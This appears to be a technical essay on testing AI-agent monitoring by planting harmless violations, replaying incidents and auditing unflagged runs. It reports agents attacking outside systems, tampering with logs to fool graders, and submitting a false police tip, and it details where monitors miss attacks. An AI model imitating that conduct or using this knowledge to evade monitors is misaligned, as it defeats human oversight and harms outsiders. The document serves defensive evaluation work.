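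These reviews also found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to fool automated graders. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is reassuring only about the attempts it observed, because a successful one would be much harder to observe. The July transcripts also already had gaps for more ordinary reasons.

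### The UK institute's incident

AISI's incident was discovered within days. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in two versions, with seven models. It had given the agents internet access so that they could work as a human attacker would. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in some of these runs targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

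On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had ended every run within an hour of the alert. Before then, the evaluation had gone about three days with no recorded violation. This was another coverage failure, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation while it ran. Its general security monitoring caught the incident because one agent happened to use Tor, and might not have raised that alert if the agent had sent the same messages over an ordinary connection.

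Outsiders probably noticed a problem before AISI did. A GitHub user publicly warned that the proposed code contained malware, and the agent kept posting replies. AISI stopped all runs within an hour of its alert, so the warning most likely came before the alert. The warning reached the maintainer and anyone else following the discussion, but AISI did not yet know its agent was taking part.

The main figures in circulation match AISI's own account, which gives 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, both in one run, so Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's separate technical report, which also gives 19 instances in 122 attempts.

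Sources differ on how much people read by hand. Pignati writes that researchers manually reviewed all 122 runs, which contain more than 212,000 messages. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* gives the same number of messages but does not claim that people read them all. AISI describes a combination of automated scanning and expert manual analysis. The safest reading is that the whole review covered 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run, and that people read some of them. The true number of unsanctioned actions could therefore be higher than the 19 counted, because an automated scan can miss some.

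It is also debatable whether all 19 actions were strictly violations. The agents were allowed to use the internet, and nobody had told them not to deceive or target real people. AISI calls the actions unsanctioned because they went beyond the scope of the test, but the prompts did not spell out that scope. In some runs, the prompt wrongly ruled out the intended solution. A monitor that compares actions with written instructions could have passed some of these actions without malfunctioning, because no written rule forbade them.

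Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI has since introduced monitoring during its evaluations. AISI is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. By August it had rescanned roughly 40,000 earlier runs, containing four million messages, according to Pignati. AISI previously had no particular reason to doubt its records for those runs.

### A false tip to the police

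The last case involved far less technical skill. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about a case, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports.

Anthropic took more than two months to discover that its AI had submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police through a website, according to press coverage summarised in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). It notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The police then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been labelled as spam and never forwarded to them. The label kept the tip from wasting detectives' time, but it also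 removed the chance that a detective would trace it back to Anthropic.

Either no monitor examined the run, or one did and let it pass. Searching for signs of internet access would not have helped much, since the task involved visiting real websites. A monitor would have had to recognise that submitting this form was unacceptable, even though the model was supposed to interact with the page.

Anthropic published its account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), two days after notifying the police. It groups the cases into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considers all of these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents, which is consistent with its September statement that the wider scan had found nothing else as severe. However, that statement leaves out less severe cases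 such as these. The account covers only the cases Anthropic has identified "to date".

### What the known cases leave out

These cases prove that violations can occur even when the record shows none. They are not enough to estimate how often this happens, because the number of known violations depends on how hard people looked as well as on how many occurred. If V violations occur and each has a probability d of being discovered, the expected number of known cases is Vd. Four known cases would be expected from five violations with d = 80% or from 80 violations with d = 5%, and the list of known cases gives no way to tell which is right.

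Violation rates per run are hard to compare because the reviews covered different kinds of runs. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Anthropic's July review found six runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic now knows of seven runs among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone, so the last rate is far too low as a measure of what a model does when it has the chance. AISI's rate is too high for that purpose, because AISI reviewed its 122 runs closely after an alert had gone off in one of them.

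The known delays are also probably shorter than typical ones, because recent violations that take a long time to discover are not on any list yet. The January incident took about seven months to discover. A July violation with the same delay would still have been undiscovered in early December 2026, about five months after it happened.

Several of the discoveries also depended on earlier ones. OpenAI's investigators could confirm what had happened partly because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and the January incident came to light because Anthropic was assembling files about the first three. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI might have taken longer to understand the alert of 19 July, and Anthropic might still have had no violation on record for any of its four incidents.

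Victims or bystanders may also notice violations that affect people outside the company. When an agent misuses a colleague's credentials inside the company, there may be no outsider to complain. But outsiders are not very reliable either. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, and the police had not seen the false tip.

The known attacks all come from cybersecurity evaluations. Models may be more likely to attack real systems when their task is to hack something and their safeguards are off, or investigators may have found attacks there because they looked there first. Anthropic's wider scan gives some support to the first explanation, since it included many transcripts from other kinds of work and found nothing else as severe. However, it could have missed violations that did not involve the internet.

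Companies also decide which of their discoveries to publish. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out which examples the company will report. OpenAI released it with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such policies make disclosure more regular, but outsiders still see only the cases that a company has found and judged worth reporting. These policies can also make a diligent developer look worse than a careless one, because a company that never searches its old transcripts will have no incidents of this kind to disclose.

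These cases make it hard for a developer to assume, without testing, that its own controls would have noticed a violation. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all employ AI safety specialists, and each had periods when its records were wrong or its staff misread warnings. But the cases are included here because someone discovered the failures, so readers can't estimate from them what share of all records showing no violations are wrong.

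## Planting harmless violations to measure detection

A developer can't calculate a miss rate from the known incidents, but can measure one by staging violations. If staff plant 50 harmless violations and the monitor flags 40, its recall on those 50 is 80%. Staff know the total because they recorded it beforehand. Shaw's weakened database setting tested a single kind of fault this way, which was enough to show that the checker could detect a lost entry. Measuring recall requires many more planted violations, including every kind that matters.

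### Setting up the test

Consider again the agent that is speeding up a data-processing program, and the folder that belongs to another team. To learn whether anyone would notice the agent copying a file from that folder, the developer can follow this procedure:

1. List the types of violation that the controls should catch, with the control that should react to each.
2. Design a harmless stand-in for each type.
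3. Insert the stand-ins at random times, through the path that ordinary agent activity takes.
4. Keep a sealed list of every insertion.
5. Hide the test from the people who respond to alerts.
6. Compare the alerts with the list and count the catches.

The types of planted violation have to be specific. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, but "unauthorised action" is too general to stage. Staff have to turn it into something like copying a file from a folder that is off limits for the task. If nobody thinks of a type of violation, nobody plants it, and the monitor's recall for it stays unknown. Before October 2026, for example, probably few developers would have listed submitting a form on a police website.

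A stand-in should break the same rule and leave the same traces as a real violation, without putting anything at risk. For the forbidden folder, staff create a folder of invented records, assign it to another team and leave it reachable from the sandbox. For a forbidden connection, they use a server the developer owns but has not put on the permitted list. For misused credentials, they leave a key that opens only an empty account. A script then copies a file from the folder, contacts the server or uses the key.

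Chally and Jenish (2026), in *Monitoring Untrusted Cyber-Offense Agents*, warn that a planted file whose name marks it as test equipment can inflate the measured detection rate. A plant that looks staged can also lower the rate, because a monitor that readily classifies environments as simulated, like the one at Anthropic, might not flag it. Staff can check for both problems by mixing plants with ordinary transcripts and asking colleagues to pick out the plants. If the colleagues do no better than chance, the plants probably have no obvious giveaway, although a language model may detect patterns that people overlook.

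Someone who neither runs the monitor nor answers its alerts should hold the sealed list, which gives the time, run and type of each planted violation and the alert that should follow. If that person circulates a hash of the list before the test starts, nobody can later delete the violations that the monitor missed without being detected. The list also helps prevent responders from dismissing a real violation as part of the exercise, because an alert that matches no entry may be real.

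Responders who know that a test is running will look harder than usual, so they should treat every alert as real. At least one person who knows about the test should be on duty to step in before a response disrupts real work. For example, OpenAI's rule is that an uncleared alert leads to a pause, so a planted violation could halt a real research job.

Staff can then count how many plants got through each of the five steps from a violation to a stop. The table shows an invented example with 60 plants.

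| Stage reached | Plants |
|---|---|
| Inserted | 60 |
| In a run that the monitor examined | 57 |
| Visible in the record | 54 |
| Flagged | 45 |
| Judged to be a real violation | 42 |
| Stopped | 41 |

The monitor flagged 45 of the 57 plants in examined runs, a recall of 79%. Only 41 of the 60 plants, or 68%, ended in a stop. The largest loss was the nine plants that the monitor received but did not flag, so this developer would gain more from a better monitor than from better logging. The timestamps also give the time to freeze.

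Containment controls are easier to test, because staff can attempt the forbidden action and check that it fails. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes automatic tests of this kind for new infrastructure code, which check that two machines can't exchange network traffic if they aren't supposed to. A similar test might have prevented Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. Before each evaluation, a script inside the test environment could have tried to load an ordinary web page. The page would have loaded, and staff would have learned that the environment had internet access, contrary to the prompts.

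### Testing the whole path

Giving a monitor a stored transcript takes much less work than staging a violation in a live system. But it tests only whether the monitor recognises a violation in what it reads, so it can miss faults elsewhere in the system.

In August 2026, a developer with an agent-monitoring business described such a fault in a control they had built to add up an agent's risky behaviour over many sessions. The control passed all 24 of its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. The tests were correct, and the control did its sums as designed. But the score it could carry into a session was capped at 0.10, and an alarm in the situation it was built for required 0.12, so it could never have fired. Ordinary traffic would not have revealed the fault, which the developer found by simulating an attack on the control.

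Wu's observer, which looks for plausible but false output, had similar trouble despite passing its offline tests. Wu first ran it in a trial mode that only reported its findings, then switched it to a live mode in which findings were supposed to lower the system's quality score and alert a person. Shortly before the switch, Wu discovered that the setting for live mode never reached the program. On the first day after the switch, the report listed findings as affecting the score, but they did not, because the program added them after it had prepared the scoring step. A code review caught this within a day. One false output planted upstream of the observer would have exposed either fault, because the score would not have moved.

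A few planted errors a day would also have measured the observer's recall over the 12 live days when it raised no flags. But they would not have covered every kind of failure, because 16 of the 24 past incidents that Wu labelled left nothing in the text the observer reads. For instance, a server process that dies silently produces no text to check.

Readers can mistake a test of one part of a monitoring system for a test of the whole. Three days after publishing the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic amended it to clarify that its adversarial testing of the monitoring used in training had covered one key component, not the full system. Anthropic also acknowledges in the document that it had not evaluated the sandboxes and blocking classifiers around its most autonomous internal agents against the risks the document lists.

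The most basic test can take very little effort. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, about 133 million exchanges from Anthropic's human-feedback contractors ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of their flags, so the gap did not show up in the log. Anthropic later reviewed stored transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

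If Anthropic had written a harmless request that was certain to trigger the classifiers and sent it through a contractor's account every week, the request would have gone unblocked in the first week. Staff would then have had about eleven fewer months of the problem to review. Sending the request through the public product would not have revealed the problem, because the classifiers there were presumably still working.

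Sampling makes the normal path harder to test. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors examine all the reasoning text from common agent setups and 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools and 0.02% of everything else. At the 0.2% rate, staff would have to insert about 1,500 planted violations to have a 95% chance that the monitor examined at least one.

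A developer can avoid this by testing the parts separately. Staff can first check the system's own counts to confirm that it samples 0.2% of the traffic. They can then send plants directly to the monitor to measure its recall. Finally, they can send a few plants through the whole path, with the system set to sample those runs every time, to confirm that the parts are connected.

### Permitted actions that look similar

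A monitor that flagged everything would catch every planted violation, so staff should pair each one with a permitted action that closely resembles it, such as copying a file from a folder the agent may use. The share of these permitted actions that the monitor flags is its false alarm rate on the cases hardest to tell from violations.

The developer whose control could never fire ran this comparison on another monitor, which blocked 50.0% of harmful sessions and 48.8% of the corresponding harmless ones. One of its rules fired when an agent took on administrator rights. It fired on 33 harmful sessions and 33 harmless ones, because agents use those rights for routine maintenance as well as for attacks. Without the harmless sessions, the developer would have known only that the monitor blocked half of the harmful ones.

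AISI's 122 runs included 10 with unsanctioned actions. A monitor with those rates would flag about five of those 10 and about 55 of the other 112. After the developer stopped the worst rules from blocking sessions, the two rates fell to 9.1% and 4.7%. In a separate experiment, a version that compared actions with a declared list of permitted tools raised no false alarms but caught none of 54 harmful cases. These figures come from the developer, which sells in this area, but most of them are unfavorable to its product.

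The test also needs many permitted examples. Wu's offline set contained only four legitimate outputs, and the observer flagged none of them. With so few cases, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. On the observer's first run with live data, one rule flagged star ratings from about ten sources as meaningless repetition, a false alarm that would have recurred daily. Wu fixed the rule the same day. Ordinary activity supplies plenty of permitted examples, but someone has to check that they are harmless.

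### Scripted violations and temptations

Running a script that copies a forbidden file tests the detector. It estimates r in the earlier formula, or the product cr if the script takes the normal path. Leaving the folder open to see whether the model copies the file tests the model instead, and estimates p.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would attempt to sabotage safety research when placed as research assistants in simulated scenarios inside an AI company.

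A good result may mean less than it seems, because a model can behave well if it recognises the test. Souly and colleagues therefore examined whether the models could tell an evaluation from real use. In a post about its simulated audits, Anthropic says it chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not mention being evaluated, but concedes that this is far from enough to rule out subtler recognition. This problem does not arise when a script copies the file, because a script cannot recognise a test.

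Monitors catch more violations when they can read an agent's reasoning. Scripted violations include none, so they may understate a monitor's recall. If staff write reasoning to go with the script, they may state the intention more plainly than a real agent would, and the test would then overstate recall.

A compromise is to instruct a model to commit the violation during an otherwise normal task. The transcript then looks more natural, as long as staff remove the instruction from the monitor's copy and the model does not mention it. Staff also have to confirm that the violation took place before counting it, since the model may refuse or fail.

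### How many plants are enough

Suppose the monitor's true recall on one type of violation is r, and staff insert n independent plants of that type. The chance that the monitor catches all of them is r^n. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest recall that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

r^n = 0.05, so r = 0.05^(1/n).

If a monitor catches all ten planted violations, staff can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that its recall is at least 74%. A monitor that misses a quarter of all violations would still catch all ten plants about 6% of the time. The next table gives the number of plants staff need to show a given recall with 95% confidence, depending on how many of them the monitor misses.

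| Recall to be shown | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These numbers apply to one type of violation. To show 95% recall on each of eight types, a developer needs at least 472 plants. The plants must also differ reasonably, because 59 copies of one transcript with the file names changed are much closer to one plant than to 59.

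Staff should set the number of planted violations in advance, because the calculation no longer holds if they keep adding more until the score looks good. Wu wrote down the conditions for moving the observer to live mode before looking at the trial data, because the people making the decision had built the observer and wanted it to succeed.

Average recall over several types of violation can be wrong even if every count behind it is right. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of forbidden connections and 20% of misused credentials. If the developer plants equal numbers of each, the monitor's average recall is 57.5%. But if nine out of ten real violations involve credentials and the rest are forbidden connections, it will catch only 27.5% of them. Nobody knows the real mix, so the developer should report recall for each type separately.

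### Anthropic's high and low scores

In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic published four recall figures for one of its monitors, a language model it calls a supervisor. The tests used stored transcripts. The last column below adds each result's lower bound at 95% confidence.

| Test cases | Number | Flagged | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of subtle attacks | 187 | 91% | 87% |
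| Attack transcripts from scholars working with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation | 46 | 98% | 90% |
| Simple attack transcripts from AISI | 37 | 100% | 92% |
| Real transcripts that staff edited to include an attack | 5 | 100% | 55% |

The most realistic test is also the smallest, with five transcripts edited from real sessions that offered good opportunities for harm. Catching all five is only weak evidence of a high detection rate. The 187 synthetic cases are less realistic but give a much tighter bound on that rate.

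In the same report, Anthropic states that neither its supervisors nor its employees had found any action in actual use that would contribute significantly to the risks under study. The recall figures make that finding more convincing, but they cover only the supervisor. Anthropic did not test the Claude Sonnet 4.5 filter that comes before it, and the supervisor cannot flag what the filter discards. Anthropic also did not evaluate its follow-up investigations, which it expected to catch blatant misbehaviour but thought might miss subtler forms.

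Another test produced much lower figures. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught eight every time, which leaves 12 that it caught in some runs but not others.

Axios also reports an overall catch rate of 50%. If that figure comes from this test, it must count an attack as caught when the monitoring flagged it in any of its ten runs, because the average over all 400 runs is lower. The eight reliable cases account for 80 catches and the 12 intermittent ones for between 12 and 108, so the monitoring flagged between 92 and 188 runs, or 23% to 47%. A monitor that reads each transcript once would therefore catch less than 50%.

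Rereading would not help much with the other 20 attacks, which escaped all ten runs. If the monitoring had a 20% chance of catching each attack on each run, only about four of the 40 would have escaped every time, so most of these 20 were probably attacks it would almost never catch. The test is therefore closer to one with 40 plants than one with 400, because repetition shows how consistently the monitoring handles a given attack but adds little information about attacks outside the set.

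Anthropic's monitoring can have recall above 90% on one set of attacks and below 50% on another, because recall depends on the cases as well as on the monitor. The 40 attacks may have been much harder than the earlier ones, and the monitor may also have differed. Nobody knows which set is more like the violations that a real agent would commit. For a developer, the 20 attacks that the monitoring never caught are perhaps the most valuable result, since staff can study what they have in common.

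### Plants that are too easy or too familiar

*UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AISI study in which the same monitor missed fewer than 1% of standard test attacks but up to 23% of better-prepared ones. A developer who had run only the standard test would have greatly overestimated how well the monitor detects attacks.

How much a wrong recall figure matters depends on its use. After a clean record, the upper limit on the violation rate is 3/(Ncr), so a fall in recall from 99.5% to 77% raises that limit by less than a third. The same fall raises the number of missed violations from 5 to 230 in every 1,000. A rough recall figure is therefore often good enough for interpreting a log, but a developer who relies on the monitor to prevent harm needs to know how well it detects hard cases.

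Recall also affects how to interpret the number of violations a monitor finds. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated pipeline had found Mythos Preview being dishonest about working around obstacles, or trying to make this harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, or one in 500,000. The upper limit on the true rate rises to one in 250,000 if the pipeline catches half of such cases, and to one in 25,000 if it catches 5%. Low recall is a particular worry here because the behaviour being measured is concealment.

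AISI made a similar allowance when it built a monitor to find models cheating on its evaluations. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. To estimate how many cases it missed, they then ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI presents the resulting counts as lower bounds. The monitor may miss a larger share of cheating than estimated, because the test included only cases that people had spotted.

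A monitor's score also loses meaning once its builders have seen the test. If staff adjust the monitor until it catches the 20 attacks that Anthropic's monitoring never caught, a perfect score on those 20 will show only that the adjustment worked. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi applies the same objection to risk assessments. Anthropic's own report lists eight ways a model might cause serious harm and argues that each is unlikely to succeed. thezvi gives that argument much weight only if the eight were a held-out test set that nobody had prepared for.

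The usual remedy is to divide the plants into two sets. Staff use one to improve the monitor and keep the other from everyone who works on it. Outsiders can also supply new cases. After testing Anthropic's monitoring, METR (2026) left the company a set of agent transcripts containing covert attacks. Wu also requires a new version of the observer to catch every old failure before it goes into use. It does not have to pass the unfamiliar cases, because that requirement would put someone under pressure to reclassify the difficult ones.

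### Reviewers who rarely see a violation

In many systems a person makes the final judgement and may go months without seeing a serious violation. The second stage of monitoring at Anthropic passes about 50 transcripts a week to researchers, according to ai.rud.is.

Airport security has the same problem, because almost none of the bags that screeners examine contain a weapon. Airports therefore use software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. The software records whether the screener reports the weapon and then shows that it was not real. The fake images also keep screeners in practice, which matters because people who search images tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

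If rarity affects transcript reviewers in the same way, plants will change the performance they are supposed to measure. A reviewer who finds five planted violations among 50 transcripts every week will come to expect them, and will probably do better than a reviewer who has seen none for months. A short test with many plants would therefore overstate how well reviewers do after it ends. Continuous planting at a steady rate avoids this because reviewers always work under the conditions of the test.

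Continuous planting may lead reviewers to assume that every violation is a drill. Staff can reduce that risk by requiring a full decision on each case and waiting until afterwards to reveal which cases were planted. The rarity of violations probably matters less for language models that review each transcript separately, because boredom doesn't affect them.

### How long a result lasts

Developers often replace their monitors and the models being monitored, and a recall figure may not hold after either change. On 2 December 2026, AISI published evidence that newer models are harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used AISI's pre-release tests to track the properties that allow a monitor to catch a model's misbehaviour, and found that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026)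 reports that in the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of one recent model's escape attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

Old test material cannot reveal such a decline. Anthropic's supervisor scored 100% on the AISI set, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model than Opus 4.6, generated the attacks in that set. The score is evidence of how well the supervisor recognises attacks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and weaker evidence of how well it recognises attacks by Opus 4.6.

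Scripted plants have the same limitation, but the script does the same thing every month, so a drop in its catch rate means that something in the monitoring or the logging has changed. A developer can keep one fixed set of plants to detect such changes and produce a second set with each new model to see whether that model is harder to monitor.

For the fixed set, a few plants a week are enough to reveal a serious fault. Suppose a monitor normally catches 90% of plants and staff insert five a week. If the monitor stops working, it will miss all five in the first week, which a working monitor would do by chance only once in 100,000 weeks. A partial decline takes longer to notice. Staff might decide to investigate whenever the monitor misses six or more of the 20 plants in a four-week period. A monitor that still caught 90% of plants would miss that many in about 1% of periods, and one that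 had fallen to 60% would do so in about 87%.

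## Replaying past incidents and auditing activity that raised no alert

When staff plant violations to test a monitor, the recall they measure depends on how well they anticipate what an agent will do. Developers can also test the monitor on real activity. In a replay test, they run it on the stored record of a known incident to see whether it would have raised an alert. In an audit, reviewers read a random sample of the activity that raised no alert and count the violations they find.

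### Anthropic's monitors and its own incidents

A careful replay feeds the transcript to the monitor one step at a time, so that the monitor receives only what it would have received live. Staff note the first action it flags. Each run in Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a monitor that raised its first flag near the end could count as detecting the incident but still be too late to prevent anything.

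For its September assessment, Anthropic tested whether several of its monitors would have caught the incidents. The main analyses cover the three incidents it disclosed in July, because it had found the January incident too recently to study in the same depth.

| Monitor | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Stop attempts to probe or leave a test environment | Caught the behaviour reliably |
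| Cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5, a public model | Block prohibited hacking | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Auto-mode classifiers | Block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | Find sabotage and extreme recklessness after the fact | Missed the Mythos 5 incident, caught the others |

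The incident the monitor missed was the one that worried Anthropic most, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that the actions were doing no real harm.

Access to an agent's reasoning usually helps a monitor, as METR's figures showed, but here it misled the monitor. In one follow-up experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls from the incident, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to take these results as evidence of a real system than the model had been during the incident. This suggests that a monitor might do better if it judged the agent's actions and their results before reading its explanation.

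Three cases are too few to rank the monitors. If a monitor catches all three, the calculation used earlier for planted violations gives 95% confidence only that its recall on incidents like these is at least 37%. If it catches two, that lower bound is about 14%.

The cyber classifiers' perfect score also needs qualifying because they flag hacking in general, which the evaluations are designed to measure. They would probably have stopped these runs even if the model had never attacked an outsider. OpenAI reports a similar result for its own production safeguards, which would have flagged high-risk outputs from ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach, but hacking was the assigned task in that evaluation.

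As with planted violations, staff also need permitted activity for comparison, which here means ordinary runs of the same evaluation. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, six of which contained an attack on an outsider. If a monitor flagged all six and 1% of the rest, replaying only the six would show perfect detection but would not reveal the roughly 1,410 false alerts.

### What happens after a block

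A stored transcript records what the agent did when nothing stopped it. If a monitor blocks an action during replay, the rest of the transcript no longer shows what would have happened next, because the agent might have given up or tried another route.

This matters less for Anthropic's live classifier, which blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so one catch per run is enough if it comes early. It matters more for auto-review, a mode of OpenAI's coding tool Codex in which a second model checks any tool call that needs elevated permissions. The second model then blocks the call or asks the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the Hugging Face incident. But if a blocked agent can carry on, the actions auto-review let through could still have been enough for a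 breach. OpenAI also found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task.

Developers can get more test cases from one incident by restarting the model from various points in the transcript and running the monitor on each new continuation. Anthropic reran its models this way to study their behaviour. Its internal research model had stopped attacking when it realised the company was real, but in most of the reruns it continued. Testing a monitor only on the original transcript would therefore have meant testing it on an unusually mild version of the incident. But the reruns all share one starting situation, so together they count for little more than one incident.

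### Hindsight

Anthropic built its live classifier after the July disclosures. The classifier looks for a model that aggressively probes or escapes its test environment, or that unexpectedly gets internet access. These criteria closely match the incidents themselves, so the classifier was likely to score well on those incidents regardless of how it would handle something new. Wu's observer had the same advantage on the past failures it was built around.

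Replaying past incidents can overstate how well a monitor works if the developer chose it for its replay results, even if nobody designed it around those incidents. Suppose a developer replays three incidents on 20 candidate monitors, each with a recall of 50%. Any one candidate has a 12.5% chance of catching all three. If the candidates' errors are independent, there is a 93% chance that at least one of them does. If the developer deploys that monitor and reports its replay score, the score will be perfect even though the monitor misses half of all violations.

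Hindsight mostly favours the monitor, so a miss is stronger evidence than a catch. Anthropic's reasoning-based monitors were also new, yet they missed one of the best-studied transcripts in the company. The auto-mode classifiers' score of two out of three is probably more representative than the live classifier's result, because Anthropic built them for its products rather than in response to these incidents.

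A developer can reduce the problem by replaying an incident on the version of the monitor that existed the day before the incident came to light, or by testing its monitors on other organisations' incidents. Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so any developer can run it through a monitor that predates the release. The transcript will become less useful for this as it enters the training data of newer language models, including those used as monitors.

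### OpenAI's claim of a day's warning

OpenAI says in its August technical report that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running in July, would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". Hugging Face's production systems were first compromised on 11 July, so the page would have gone out by 10 July. The alert that eventually led OpenAI to the breach came on 19 July.

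The claim is plausible because the monitor would have had plenty to detect: agents had reached the public internet on 8 July, and on 9 July two of them gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. But OpenAI revised and substantially expanded this monitoring after the incident, so the hindsight problem applies here too. The page's usefulness would also have depended on how many other pages the team received that week.

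Replaying a transcript also assumes that the monitor examines the run, which OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not do in July. OpenAI had focused this monitoring on employees' coding agents more than on research workloads. In August it was still extending the system, with the stated goal of covering all workloads in which a model has access to tools.

It is also unclear what the security team would have done if paged. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs before the breach and failed to act on them. The closest thing to a test of paging in OpenAI's account is the alert of 27 June, when responders underestimated the activity and let the run continue.

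OpenAI's newer rule, which calls for a pause unless the teams can show that the flag is false, might have changed that decision. The flag of 27 June was correct, so the responders would have had to pause the run under a strict reading of the rule. But the rule applies only once the teams have been paged, and only the most severe alerts page them around the clock. If the person or system that sorts alerts had made the same misjudgement as the responders, the rule would not have applied.

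A day's warning is also short compared with how long OpenAI took to respond in July. It began shutting down the evaluation on 20 July, the day after the alert. At that pace, most of the warning time would have passed before anyone stopped the agents. A replay can't show how people would have responded, but an unannounced drill with a planted violation can at least measure how they respond now.

In a different kind of counterfactual experiment, OpenAI gave models the ExploitGym tasks again with the system prompt and software that surround the public version of Codex. In preliminary results, their tendency to compromise systems outside the exercise could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. Unlike a replay, this experiment tests how often a model breaks the rules under different instructions, so it provides no evidence about whether a monitor would notice.

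### Random samples of unflagged activity

Auditing activity that raised no alert can uncover violations that replays leave out because nobody had found them yet. It also gives an estimate of how many remain undetected.

The estimate depends on the sample being random, with every unflagged run having the same known chance of selection. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts was a targeted search that selected only those with signs of internet access for further review. A search like this usually finds more violations for the same effort, but its results can't be scaled up to all transcripts because the ones it sets aside have no chance of further review. A random sample also reflects the real mix of violations, which staff have to guess when they plant test violations.

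OpenAI described a layered monitoring system on 29 October 2026. It says it evaluates the system by auditing current internal traffic, testing on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. Each layer sends the activity it flags to the next layer, reportedly along with a random 5% sample.

Sending a random sample of unflagged runs to the next layer gives the developer a running estimate of how many violations the first layer misses. The sample does little to catch violations directly. If the first layer catches 75% of violations, sending on a random 5% of the runs it doesn't flag raises the share of violations that reach the next layer to only 76.25%. If the first layer flags 1% of all runs, the sample also makes the next layer's workload about six times as large.

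Reviewers should record how serious each violation is, because a count alone can hide a change in severity. When OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from one of the training runs behind the main model in the July incident, it found unauthorised communication between agents throughout, at a roughly constant overall rate. But the more significant cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply as training went on.

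### From three finds to an estimate

Suppose a developer's monitor examined all activity over some period, correctly flagged 40 violations, and raised no alert on 1,000,000 runs. Reviewers read a random 5% of the unflagged runs, or 50,000, and find 3 violations. Each sampled run represents 20 unflagged runs, so the best estimate is that the monitor missed 60 violations. It therefore caught 40 of about 100 violations, a recall of about 40%.

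Another sample of the same size might easily have contained one violation or six, so the developer calculates a 95% interval for the average number of violations in such samples. The interval runs from 0.62 to 8.77. If the average were 0.62, a sample would contain three or more violations only 2.5% of the time. If it were 8.77, a sample would contain three or fewer 2.5% of the time. Multiplying both averages by 20 gives a range of roughly 12 to 175 missed violations. The monitor's recall is then between 40/(40 + 175), or 19%, and 40/(40 + 12), or 77%.

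This is a wide range, but the developer has still learned a good deal. Before the audit, the log contained 40 violations and no sign of any others. Now the developer can be fairly sure that there were at least a dozen more, and that the monitor's recall is not 90%. (The range is wider still if all three finds came from one agent working on one task.)

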